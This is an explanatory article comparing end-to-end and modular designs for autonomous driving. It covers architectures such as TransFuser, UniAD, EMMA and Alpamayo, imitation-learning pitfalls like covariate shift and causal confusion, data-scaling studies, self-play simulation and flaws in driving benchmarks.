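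One branch of the network processes the picture and another processes the grid. At four points, the branches exchange information through attention, which scores how relevant each patch of the picture or grid is to every other patch and mixes in information in proportion to those scores. A distant traffic light in the picture can therefore affect how the network represents a crossing car in the grid. The branches produce a summary of 512 numbers, which a small network turns into four waypoints. Conventional controllers convert the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.

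The network learns to produce waypoints close to those of an expert, in this case a rule-based program that reads the true position of every road user from the simulator. Auxiliary perception supervision also trains it to estimate depth across the image, label regions with classes such as road, vehicle, pedestrian and red light, draw an overhead map of the road and its markings, and put boxes around other vehicles.

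The part that chooses the waypoints never reads the boxes or the maps, so engineers could remove those outputs after training without changing the path. The extra tasks help because training on them also adjusts the shared layers. Four waypoints provide only eight numbers per scene, which is very little for learning what a pedestrian looks like, while depth and labels provide targets across the whole image. TransFuser's driving score was 44 out of 100 without any of the extra tasks, compared with 49 to 57 for training runs that included all four tasks.

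### Stages that pass on learned features

UniAD, the system in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2022), keeps the pipeline's stages inside one network but changes what passes between them. It converts the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of learned features laid out as if seen from above. *VLP* (2024) lists the five modules that follow as object tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction (which patches of ground other road users will fill) and planning.

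UniAD's tracker passes on a query for the pedestrian, a string of a few hundred numbers whose meaning the network learned in training, whereas a modular pipeline would add the pedestrian to its object list. A query might encode that the person is turning round, if that helps the later modules, but the numbers aren't labelled, so nobody can tell by reading them. The forecasting module takes in the object queries, the bird's-eye view and similar queries for the lanes, and outputs several possible paths for each road user. UniAD is also trained to output boxes and lanes, which engineers can display.

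Hu and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the stages. Planning a path directly from images, without supervising perception or prediction, makes it too hard to ensure safety and understand the system on busy city streets. Attaching many tasks to shared layers without ordering them can also worsen performance on some tasks, an effect called negative transfer. The researchers therefore arranged the tasks so that each one supports the plan.

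The stages that end-to-end systems keep take time to run. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) timed UniAD at 465 milliseconds per frame, of which tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy took 72% and planning about 2%. A rival design that replaced those four stages with a much simpler model of the surroundings took 138 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 6.5 metres in 465 milliseconds and 1.9 metres in 138. Faster computers reduce both times, but the saving is why researchers keep asking which stages a planner needs.

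VAD, a successor to UniAD, keeps four modules and represents lanes and movements as lines made of points, whereas UniAD also uses dense grids. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), this makes VAD much faster. A later version, VADv2, instead learns to output a probability for each path in a large fixed set.

The change deals with a weakness of training a network to minimise the squared distance from recorded paths, which makes it output their average. If a box lies in the road, and half of the recorded drivers passed it on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the box. A network that assigns probabilities to paths can give each side one half and then pick one.

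### Driving models that also write

Engineers make a vision-language-action model by taking a large model already trained on images and text and training it further to drive. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one at Waymo from Google's Gemini. It takes in video from cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as written coordinates. It then outputs, also as text, a list of coordinates for where the car should go next. With a different instruction, the same model outputs object boxes, lanes, or whether the road ahead is blocked.

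In its simplest form, EMMA needs no human labels, because the recorded drive already contains the path it should predict. A fuller version writes a rationale before the path, in which it describes the scene, lists critical objects with their coordinates, describes what they are doing, and names one of 12 driving decisions. The rationale improved planning by 6.7%, though the scene description contributed nothing to the gain.

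EMMA's training still relies on parts of the modular pipeline. To produce training examples of these rationales, Hwang and colleagues used existing perception and prediction models to pick out the critical road users, and Gemini to describe them. If the perception and prediction models overlook a kind of hazard, the rationales will tend to leave it out too.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a similar model that uses a separate network to produce the path. The model converts images into tokens, the units that language models process, using 160 tokens for an image of 448 by 280 pixels. The language model writes a short explanation that links a decision to its causes. A smaller network called the action expert then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It represents the path as accelerations and curvatures because sensor noise in raw positions disrupted training.

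The action expert generates paths by flow matching, which also avoids the averaging problem. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training procedure. It takes a recorded sequence of actions a and a set of random numbers n of the same size, and blends them:

z = (1 − t)n + ta,

with t drawn at random between 0 and 1. The blend is pure noise at t = 0 and the recorded actions at t = 1. Training teaches the network to output a − n, the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. On the road, the system starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it arrives at a path. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the model can produce a pass on the left or on the right.

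These models still keep the pipeline's order. *MOJITO* (2026) notes that even vision-language-action systems usually pass compressed features to a separate planner, and that information flows only from perception to planning. The planner therefore can't make the perception stage reprocess part of the scene, such as a gap between two vans.

The 2026 versions differ greatly in size. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters and used about 72 gigabytes of memory when NVIDIA tested it on a data-centre processor. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, with a two-billion-parameter language model that fits on an in-car computer. It writes out its reasoning only when a situation requires it. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from image to path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2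 to 2.6 metres.

### What the planning loss can teach perception

Joint training has one main technical advantage, which a little calculus makes clear. Let perception turn the sensor data into features z using its parameters θ, and let the planner turn z into a path τ. The planning loss L measures how far τ lies from the path a good driver took. By the chain rule, the effect of perception's parameters on the loss is

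∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂τ × ∂τ/∂z × ∂z/∂θ.

From left to right, the factors measure how the loss changes with the path, the path with the features, and the features with perception's parameters. In a modular pipeline, the detection threshold either keeps or drops each box, so a tiny change in a confidence score almost always leaves the object list, and therefore the path, unchanged. The derivative is then zero, and no correction reaches the detector. In an end-to-end system, the learned features change smoothly, so the correction reaches the perception parameters.

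Suppose a detector gives two pedestrians a confidence of 0.28 each, one stepping out between the vans and the other walking on the far pavement. A common detection loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27 for each, so the detector's training gives them equal weight, although only the first affects how the car should drive. The recorded driver braked hard and stopped within 14 metres, whereas a car that ignored the first pedestrian would be 28 metres down the road after two seconds. The planning loss penalises that 14-metre gap, and training corrects the features that should have registered the person in the road. The person on the pavement changes neither path, so the planning loss produces no correction for them.

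Joint training also prepares later stages for the errors that earlier stages make. Hu and colleagues note that researchers usually develop prediction separately and train it on human-labelled boxes, which a car on the road never has. A prediction module trained together with the tracker receives the tracker's imperfect output and can learn how much weight to give it.

The planning loss is a narrow teacher, though. It corrects perception only where the recorded driver did something different from the system. A driver who passed a half-hidden child without noticing leaves no trace of the child in the recorded path, whereas a human labeller would have drawn a box. This is a good reason to keep the perception tasks, and the usual training loss is a sum,

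L = L_plan + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …,

where L₁, L₂ and so on are errors in detection, mapping and the other tasks. Engineers choose the weights λ, so they still have to judge how much each stage matters.

The correction does not always reach every layer. UniAD's published training recipe first trains tracking and mapping, then trains everything together except the layers that process the images and build the bird's-eye view, which it freezes to save memory. The planning loss therefore corrects the later modules but not the layers that first process the picture of the pedestrian.

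### When small errors lead somewhere new

Most of these systems learn to drive by imitation learning, copying recorded human or expert driving. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example with one right answer. In real driving, though, each decision affects what the cameras record next. Once a car drifts off line, the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, as Pomerleau found with ALVINN, so its next error is likely to be larger. This mismatch between the situations in training and those met while driving is called covariate shift.

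In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much a driving system's errors can compound. Suppose the system errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like those in its training data, and each step of bad driving adds one penalty point. In the worst case, an error at step t takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and all the remaining steps go badly too, so that one error can add up to T − t + 1 points on a drive of T steps. The expected penalty over the whole drive is then about εT²/2, and their theorem gives a simple upper bound of εT². If the car recovered at once from every error, the expected penalty would be only εT.

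A minute of driving at 10 steps a second has T = 600. If the system makes one error in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001), the ceiling is 0.001 × 600² = 360 points lost out of a possible 600. A car that recovers immediately from each error loses 0.6 points on average. The actual loss can be well below the ceiling even without recovery. The chance of at least one error is 45%, and a car that never recovers from its first error drives badly for about 149 steps on average. The rate of growth matters more than the exact figure. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the loss for a car that recovers, but can roughly quadruple it for one that does not, until most of the drive is already bad.

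If engineers halve ε by collecting more ordinary driving data, both figures halve, but the T² term remains. To change the growth rate, they have to teach the car to recover from its errors.

### When the network learns the wrong cause

Causal confusion can occur even when the system copies its training data almost perfectly. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described the standard example in 2019. In it, a camera inside the car also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking better than anything in the street does, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on.

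If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records 10 frames a second, the brake indicator light is already on in about 29 of the 30 braking frames. A network that brakes whenever the light is on gets those 29 right, or 97%. It misses the first frame, when a pedestrian appeared and the driver decided to brake. When the network drives, no human presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes. More recordings wouldn't help, because the light and the braking go together in all of them.

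Engineers can cover a dashboard light, but the car's own recent motion reveals much the same information. A car that has been slowing usually keeps slowing, and a stationary car usually stays where it is for the next tenth of a second. Chitta and colleagues call the result the inertia problem, in which a trained car stops in traffic and never sets off again. They added a rule that makes TransFuser's car creep forward at up to 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds after 55 seconds without moving, unless the lidar detects something just in front of it. They also gave the network only the current moment's sensor data, because earlier work had found that adding past frames did not reliably improve driving. This removes a misleading clue, but it also removes direct evidence of how fast a pedestrian is moving.

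The same weakness distorts results on nuScenes, a popular test. In figures that Hwang and colleagues reproduce, a simple network that received the car's own motion but no camera images predicted the next three seconds of recorded driving with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD.

The labels for written reasoning can introduce a version of this fault. Alpamayo-R1 reports that some explanations in existing datasets cite events from later in the video, which the driver could not yet have known about. Its own annotators first mark the moment of decision, and may then cite only causes visible up to that point. They also choose the decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding and keeping to the lane, because free-form labels were often just vague advice to be careful.

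### Corrective data and practice in simulation

The oldest remedy for covariate shift is to train the network on examples of recovery. Pomerleau created them for ALVINN by shifting images sideways. NVIDIA recorded each drive with three cameras, and the left and right ones supplied the view from an off-centre car. Software simulated other shifts and rotations by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars and poles. The team labelled each shifted image with the steering that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes an early trial in which the team fixed GoPro cameras to a vehicle with suction cups and let the trained network drive a small wheeled robot. TransFuser uses the same approach in training, rotating the sensor data by up to 20 degrees and correcting the waypoints to match.

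Shifted images cover errors that engineers can anticipate. DAgger, a method that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, finds the others by letting the trained system drive. An expert marks what the system should have done in each situation it reached, engineers add these examples to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The new examples come from the system's own mistakes, so they teach it to recover. They also help with causal confusion, because they include moments when the brake light was off and the expert would have braked.

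In a simulator, a program like TransFuser's expert can label the right action automatically and safely. On real roads, labelling is harder because people are poor at judging the right steering angle for a car they aren't driving. But each time a human takes over from a supervised car, the car records both a situation the system handled badly and the human's response.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to copy. The system drives in a simulator, where it receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. Because the system experiences the results of its own errors, it loses points for drifting off course or for braking only when a light is already on. In 2024 Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end system trained by reinforcement learning alone that matched imitation. They thought rewards probably gave too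 weak a signal to train the deep layers that interpret images. They also warned that simple rewards can encourage risky driving.

Reinforcement learning has worked better as a second stage, after the network has learned to see and steer by imitation. In 2025, Alpamayo-R1 used it to improve the model's written reasoning, which a larger model graded, and to make the planned path agree with that reasoning. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge by having it drive in closed-loop simulation, and reports that this improved its driving in simulation by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. What a system learns this way depends on the simulator. A camera-based model needs new realistic images for each simulated moment, and Hwang and colleagues list the computing needed to produce them as one of the obstacles to putting EMMA on the road.

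### What the companies say they run

Waymo's EMMA is a research model, not the system that drives its taxis. It drives from cameras alone, and Hwang and colleagues list its inability to combine camera data with lidar or radar as a limitation. Waymo's December 2025 post on demonstrably safe AI comes closer to describing the taxis, and it presents a model with two front ends. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features, and a vision-language model based on Gemini handles rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and produces the car's path. Large versions, too slow to run in a car, train smaller ones that do. The post leaves out the losses used in joint training, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the planning error shapes perception.

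Tesla has described its system mainly in talks and posts. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described a single network that takes in camera video, the car's motion, sound and the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network, from the control outputs back to the layers that process the pixels. He said the network can also output a three-dimensional map of occupied space and explanations in plain language. If so, Tesla's network also keeps perception, perhaps as a training aid, as in TransFuser. Tesla has not published a paper showing whether the driving output depends on the occupancy map or the two only share layers.

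Wayve has published papers on GAIA, which generates artificial driving video, and has demonstrated LINGO, which links driving with language. Both are research models, not the driving software that Wayve licenses to carmakers. Public information about that software comes from the company's presentations, including the diagram with a separate safety component.

Chinese carmakers have changed designs quickly. In 2024, for example, Li Auto released a two-part system to customers, with an end-to-end network for ordinary driving and a slower vision-language model for difficult scenes. *DriveVLM*, an earlier research paper it worked on with Tsinghua University, describes a similar arrangement. In 2025 the company moved to a single vision-language-action model.

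XPeng announced in November 2025 that its new model would go from vision to action without first translating the scene into words. Huawei's executives also rejected the route through language. The system Huawei presented in April 2025 has a "world action" model in the car and a "world engine" in the cloud that generates difficult scenes for training. Both companies disagree with Li Auto partly because writing a sentence takes a fraction of a second, during which the car keeps moving. NVIDIA's Edge model is a compromise that writes only when needed. The 2025 announcements may not describe the cars these companies were selling at the end of 2026, and none included enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the system.

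NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with computers and software, has released more than any of these companies. Anyone can download its models, although NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025) limits the first of them to non-commercial use. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) promotes the models, along with a simulator and a training framework, as a foundation for robotaxis. Outsiders can therefore run the models and measure their behavior, which they cannot do with the software in a Tesla or a Waymo. According to the model card for Alpamayo 2 Super, a carmaker that adopts the model would still have to adapt it to its own sensors and test it.

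## Which design needs less data?

A modular pipeline can usually learn from fewer hours of driving, but people or software must first label the objects in its training images and lidar scans. An end-to-end system can learn from driving logs with little labelling, but it tends to need many more of them. Both designs have too few examples of dangerous situations, which are rare in recordings of ordinary driving.

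### The 2016 argument for splitting the task

The best-known theoretical case for modular design is Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both men worked at Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded and which sells carmakers driver-assistance technology built around separate perception modules. They had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the mathematics is short enough for readers to check.

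A driving system meets random situations on the road and fails in a small fraction of them. Engineers want that fraction to be at most ε. The sample complexity is the number of examples they need to reach this target with a chosen level of confidence.

Developing a system takes at least as much data as testing it. If the target failure rate is ε, a system that fails twice as often will fail once in every 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, testers will probably see no failures, and so cannot tell this system from one that meets the target. Testing a system as a single unit therefore takes something like 1/ε examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more, though they do not prove it.

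Splitting the system up lets engineers multiply probabilities. Suppose a car has separate camera, radar and lidar detectors, and hits a vehicle only if all three miss it. The detectors need not be fully independent. It is enough that each one's chance of a miss, given that the others have already missed, is at most c times its ordinary chance. Then for T detectors with miss rates P₁ to P_T,

P(all miss) ≤ c^T × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T.

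If each detector misses one vehicle in a million and c is 1.1, the bound for three detectors is about 1.3 in a billion billion.

Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that the car misses at most one vehicle in a billion. By a lemma in the paper, if they see no failures in m examples, the true failure rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, the bound for the whole system is 12/m, so they need 12 billion examples without a failure. With three detectors, each can miss up to about one vehicle in a thousand. Sharing δ among the three and including c gives a bound of (18/m)³, so 18,000 examples are enough. A fourth detector would lower the guaranteed rate to one in a trillion with about 19,000 examples, whereas testing the whole system to that standard would take 12 trillion. The gap grows exponentially with the number of detectors.

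Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate the whole car's failure rate by adding up the failure rates of all its parts and the chance that the car fails although every part worked. Their example of the latter is a sudden tyre explosion, and they assume that the chance of such failures is close to zero.

### What the assumption costs

The argument that splitting the system reduces the data needed relies on an assumption, and checking that assumption would take roughly as much data as the split was supposed to avoid. In the example with three detectors, engineers would have to show that the third one rarely misses a vehicle that the other two have missed. Such cases occur about once in a million examples, and engineers would need thousands of them, so the check would take billions of examples.

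Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give reasons for expecting detectors to work better in dangerous situations. Vehicles in a dangerous position are close and so easier to see, and a rare type of vehicle is more likely to be at the roadside than straight ahead. This is plausible when following traffic on a motorway, but less so for a pedestrian between parked vans, who is at risk partly because the vans hide most of their body. Fog also degrades cameras and lidar at the same time.

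The reduction in data comes from redundancy, not from the interfaces between stages. If one detector feeds one planner, a failure of either can cause a crash, so their failure rates add instead of multiplying. Two end-to-end networks using different sensors could in principle reduce the data needed as much as two detectors. A pipeline can also fail when every part works to specification, for instance when a mattress on the road fits none of the detector's classes, so the crash risk that the parts' failure rates leave out may be much larger than the risk of a burst tyre.

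The result also does not predict how many hours of driving a real network needs. Later theoretical work on a related question found a smaller gap. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies tasks, unrelated to driving, that apply one learned function many times in a row. The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps if the learner sees every intermediate answer, and grows at most in proportion to the steps if it sees only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the final answer takes no examples, while learning the single step takes many.

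### Two experiments with an interface in the middle

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, tested whether an interface helps a car apply what it learned in simulation to the real world. One network labelled each part of a camera image "road" or "not road". A second network turned that map into two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead, and a conventional controller steered towards them. The team trained the first network on Cityscapes, a public set of hand-labelled images of real streets. They trained the second on 28 hours of simulated driving without other traffic, using the first network's imperfect maps so that it would learn to cope with their errors.

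They then ran the system on a one-fifth-scale truck on real roads, with no further training. It completed 9 of 11 short runs, and all 11 when the team had also artificially varied the training images. The best network that went straight from images to waypoints or controls completed 3. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, the modular truck missed 4 of 23 turns, and it got stuck on a kerb once and needed rescuing.

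The comparison favoured the modular truck, because its first network was trained on real streets and the rival networks only on simulated ones. The design was meant to provide this advantage by letting the team combine labelled real images with free simulated driving. The experiment does not show how an image-only network trained on real driving would have done. Also, a map of road and not-road leaves out traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars.

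Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, measured the data saving more directly. They trained networks to steer a car through the city in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the equivalent of 3.5 hours of driving by the game's autopilot. Some networks received only the image. Others also received depth, object labels and similar information from the game engine, and they completed roughly twice the share of routes in unfamiliar parts of the map. Object labels and depth helped most.

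The game engine's information was perfect, so the researchers also trained a network to estimate it from the image. The estimates still helped, and an identical network trained without those labels needed about ten times as much driving data to perform as well. All the networks drove almost perfectly on routes they had trained on, so the labels mainly helped them to generalise. The comparison of driving hours doesn't include the labels, though, which are free in a game but expensive to produce for real streets.

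Both experiments are now dated, and used small networks and a few hours of data. More recent work still gives the planner a condensed view, but lets the network learn how to condense it. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) began with a camera-based system whose planner received a bird's-eye grid of 10,000 cells. When they masked the edges of the grid and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger patches, the system's success rate on simulated test routes rose from 36% to 57%, though its average error against recorded paths barely changed. Merging further, to 240 patches, cut the success rate to 41%. With the full grid, the planner often attended to distant and irrelevant places, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised landmarks.

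### Labels are expensive, and driving logs come with their own

"The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding" reports that labelling and checking each of the dataset's 5,000 most finely labelled images took more than an hour and a half on average. At that rate, labelling every frame from one camera for one hour, at ten frames a second, would take more than 54,000 hours. Companies label selected frames by hand and use software to label many of the others, which copies the software's mistakes into the training data.

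A driving log needs no hand labelling, because it already records what the driver did next. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers can also retrain the system on moments when a driver corrected it, without labelling every frame.

The recorded path is a sparse label. TransFuser's training, for example, used only a few waypoints per scene. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a way to get more from the same log by also training the model to predict future camera images, which are already recorded and need no labeling.

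A modular planner can also learn from the driving of every other car in perception's object lists. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained models only on other road users, then used them to predict the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching others helped as much as two to three miles of recorded driving by Waymo's own drivers. All the data came from Waymo's cars, so the watched vehicles were on the same streets, and watching others might help less elsewhere. A network that works directly from camera images can't use these examples in the same way, because nobody recorded the view from the other cars.

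### How far more driving helps

Zheng, Yang and colleagues worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to train a system on up to 4 million recorded clips, about 30,000 hours (*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2024). The error between planned and recorded paths fell in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of clips, so doubling the data cut the error by 12% and halving the error took about 40 times the data. In closed-loop tests, where the system drove in simulation, its safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

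At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simpler network, from camera images straight to a path, on between 16 and 8,192 hours. They estimated that a further 1% improvement in its error three seconds ahead would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement 273,000. The cost rises so steeply because their fitted curve has a floor,

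error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396),

with the error scaled so that the worst result equals 1. At 8,192 hours the second term is only about 0.038, so even unlimited data would lower the error by less than 7%.

The floor is specific to that network. A version with a larger image-processing part reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours. Neither version drove well. On two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the distance between road departures levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to covariate shift.

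A much larger study from Waymo had more encouraging results. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models of different sizes. As they increased computing power, model size and data together, the models' prediction error kept falling. So did the number of failures in closed-loop simulation, where a failure meant a collision or getting much further ahead or behind than the human driver had. With more computing power, it was best to enlarge the model about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which suggests that driving needs more data relative to model size.

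Waymo's models took tracked objects, lane maps and traffic light states as input, not images. The study therefore shows that a learned planner in a modular system keeps improving with more data. Baniodeh and colleagues do not determine whether an end-to-end system would need more data or less.

The levelling-off in the other two studies may have come more from how the planners chose a path than from end-to-end training. Holtz and colleagues compared a planner that outputs one best path with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise much as Alpamayo-R1's action expert does. The single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner started slightly behind, but its success rate was still climbing steadily at the largest dataset tested. The scenes came from a simulator with a rule-based expert, so the result has not been tested on real streets,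 which are more varied.

### Why rare events dominate

In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the driving was keeping to a lane, 5.2% was turning and 3% was changing lanes. Most extra hours of driving data therefore repeat what the network already does well. If a particular hazard occurs once in a million miles, Waymo's 5.6 million miles would contain five or six examples.

Choosing training data carefully helps more than adding data indiscriminately. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of manoeuvre that their system handled badly, both involving side roads. When they doubled the number of examples of these manoeuvres but kept the total amount of training data the same, the path error in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples cut the error by 22.8% to 32.9%, even though this added only hundreds or thousands of clips.

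Good average driving scores can also hide poor handling of near-collisions. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on increasing amounts of data, then used simple classifiers to extract predictions of other vehicles' movements from the networks' internal signals. With more data, driving scores improved and the networks got better at ignoring distant traffic. In near-collisions, however, they took the critical vehicle into account too late. The planners received exact vehicle positions, so perception did not cause the delay. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the network usually made its plan safer.

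One advantage of modular systems is that a detector can learn what an overturned trailer looks like from any labeled recording of one, even if it was lying harmlessly in a field. The car's recorded path contains no information about such a trailer, so an end-to-end system can learn from it only with auxiliary perception supervision, which also needs labels. Both designs still need examples of how to drive when a trailer is lying across the lane.

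### Self-play without cameras

Simulation can produce any number of dangerous situations, and it takes the least computing when it leaves out the images. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an image-free simulator built at Apple. In self-play, copies of one driving program share a simulated road and improve by reinforcement learning. The copies in Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion kilometres. A single computer with eight graphics processors simulated 42 years of driving per hour. At that rate, it would take about 75 minutes to simulate as many hours of driving as Waymo's whole dataset contains. The finished program averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

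The simulator is fast because it only updates the positions and velocities in an object list and never draws a street. This also means that the planner always receives everyone's true position, so the 3 million kilometres include no crashes that begin with a missed pedestrian. Adding a perception error model like the one Piazzoni and colleagues built would make it possible to test for some of these crashes with fairly little extra computation.

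Gigaflow's simulation had other limits. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that it used only artificial maps. According to *SHRED* (2026), its pedestrians, cyclists and cars all moved by the same equations, which is not the case in SHRED's own simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the approach with public software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting programs did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

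Self-play trains on maps instead of recorded driving, and it needs many of them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), programs trained on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests against simple rule-driven traffic, compared with 3.2% for programs trained on 10,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, partly because programs that learn only from one another can develop habits that people find strange. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a program to a new city through self-play on that city's map.

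A planner trained this way still has to be connected to cameras. SHRED's review of earlier work describes TerraTransfer, which matches a self-play planner to a pretrained vision network, much as Müller and colleagues connected a driving policy trained in simulation to a network trained on real streets. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains from pixels, in a simulator that gives up some realism for speed. Video generators trained on driving footage may provide more realistic images. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that the amount of footage was not yet the limiting factor for such a model at 5,500 hours, but it measured the quality of the video, not of any driving learned from it. Ordinary footage also contains very few examples of rare hazards such as overturned trailers.

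## Which design drives more reliably, and does better perception help?

Researchers measure driving in two ways. In an open-loop test, a system receives a recorded moment and proposes a path, which software compares with the one the human driver took. The system never controls the car, so its mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the system steers the car, nearly always in simulation, and the next sensor readings depend on where the car went. Most published comparisons of driving systems rely on a few of these tests, and some of the tests have faults large enough to change how the systems rank.

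### What each test gives the planner

| Test | What the planner receives | What happens after it plans |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Recorded camera images | Nothing. Software measures the distance from the human driver's path and checks for overlaps with other road users |
| nuPlan | The true position of every object, and a detailed map | The car follows the plan and keeps replanning |
| NAVSIM | Recorded camera images, sometimes with lidar | The car follows one plan for four seconds |
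| HUGSIM | Images rendered from three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets | The car drives until it crashes, leaves the route or finishes |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data from CARLA | The car drives a short route among traffic that reacts to it |

Only nuPlan gives every planner perfect perception, so a car can crash there because of a bad plan but never because the system overlooked a pedestrian. Researchers sometimes also run a planner with perfect information in the camera-based tests, as a reference.

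The scores also treat crashes differently. *Mosaic* describes nuPlan's usual test set, which has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. Software runs each scenario either with other cars replaying their recorded movements or with cars that follow simple rules for keeping their distance, and a serious safety violation reduces the scenario's score to zero. NAVSIM's second version also multiplies:

score = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the quality terms).

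The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and ignoring traffic lights. The quality terms cover near-misses, progress, lane keeping and comfort. Bench2Drive is more forgiving. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives its driving score as

driving score = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ × Pᵢ₁ × Pᵢ₂ × …,

where Rᵢ is the share of route i that the car completed and each P is a multiplier for one infraction. CARLA's standard multiplier for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that runs someone over and then finishes the route scores 50 out of 100. The success rate, which counts only routes finished without a safety-critical infraction, is the better guide to reliability.

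Even the path error on nuScenes has more than one definition. One convention averages the errors at one, two and three seconds, while another averages the errors at all the moments up to each of those times. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, measured the same UniAD planner at 0.947 metres by the first convention and 0.648 by the second. The choice of collision test can also reverse a ranking. Look's hand-written planner had a higher collision rate than UniAD on the usual coarse test (0.75% against 0.28%) but a lower one on a test that uses the car's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%).

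### A network that drives blind

The best-known fault in open-loop testing is that a network without cameras can match the human path on nuScenes more closely than UniAD does. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes an early case, a small network built at Baidu that used neither cameras nor lidar. Its path error was about 20% lower than that of systems with those sensors, but they did better on collisions.

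*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the data. Driving in nuScenes is relatively simple, so a system that knows the car's speed can come close to the human path by continuing the current motion. The paper found that end-to-end systems given the speed relied mainly on it and made little use of perception.

A rare emergency also barely changes the average path error. In the city street example, the recorded driver brakes from 13.9 metres per second and stops within 14 metres. A system that misses the pedestrian and carries on is 3.5 metres ahead of the recorded driver's position after one second, 14 metres after two and 28 metres after three, for an average error of about 15 metres. If one test scene in a thousand is like this, missing the pedestrian every time adds 1.5 centimetres to the average, compared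 with the 21-centimetre gap between UniAD's planner and Look's best.

The blind network's fault is obvious when it has to drive. *DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the network's success rate on Bench2Drive's 220 routes as zero.

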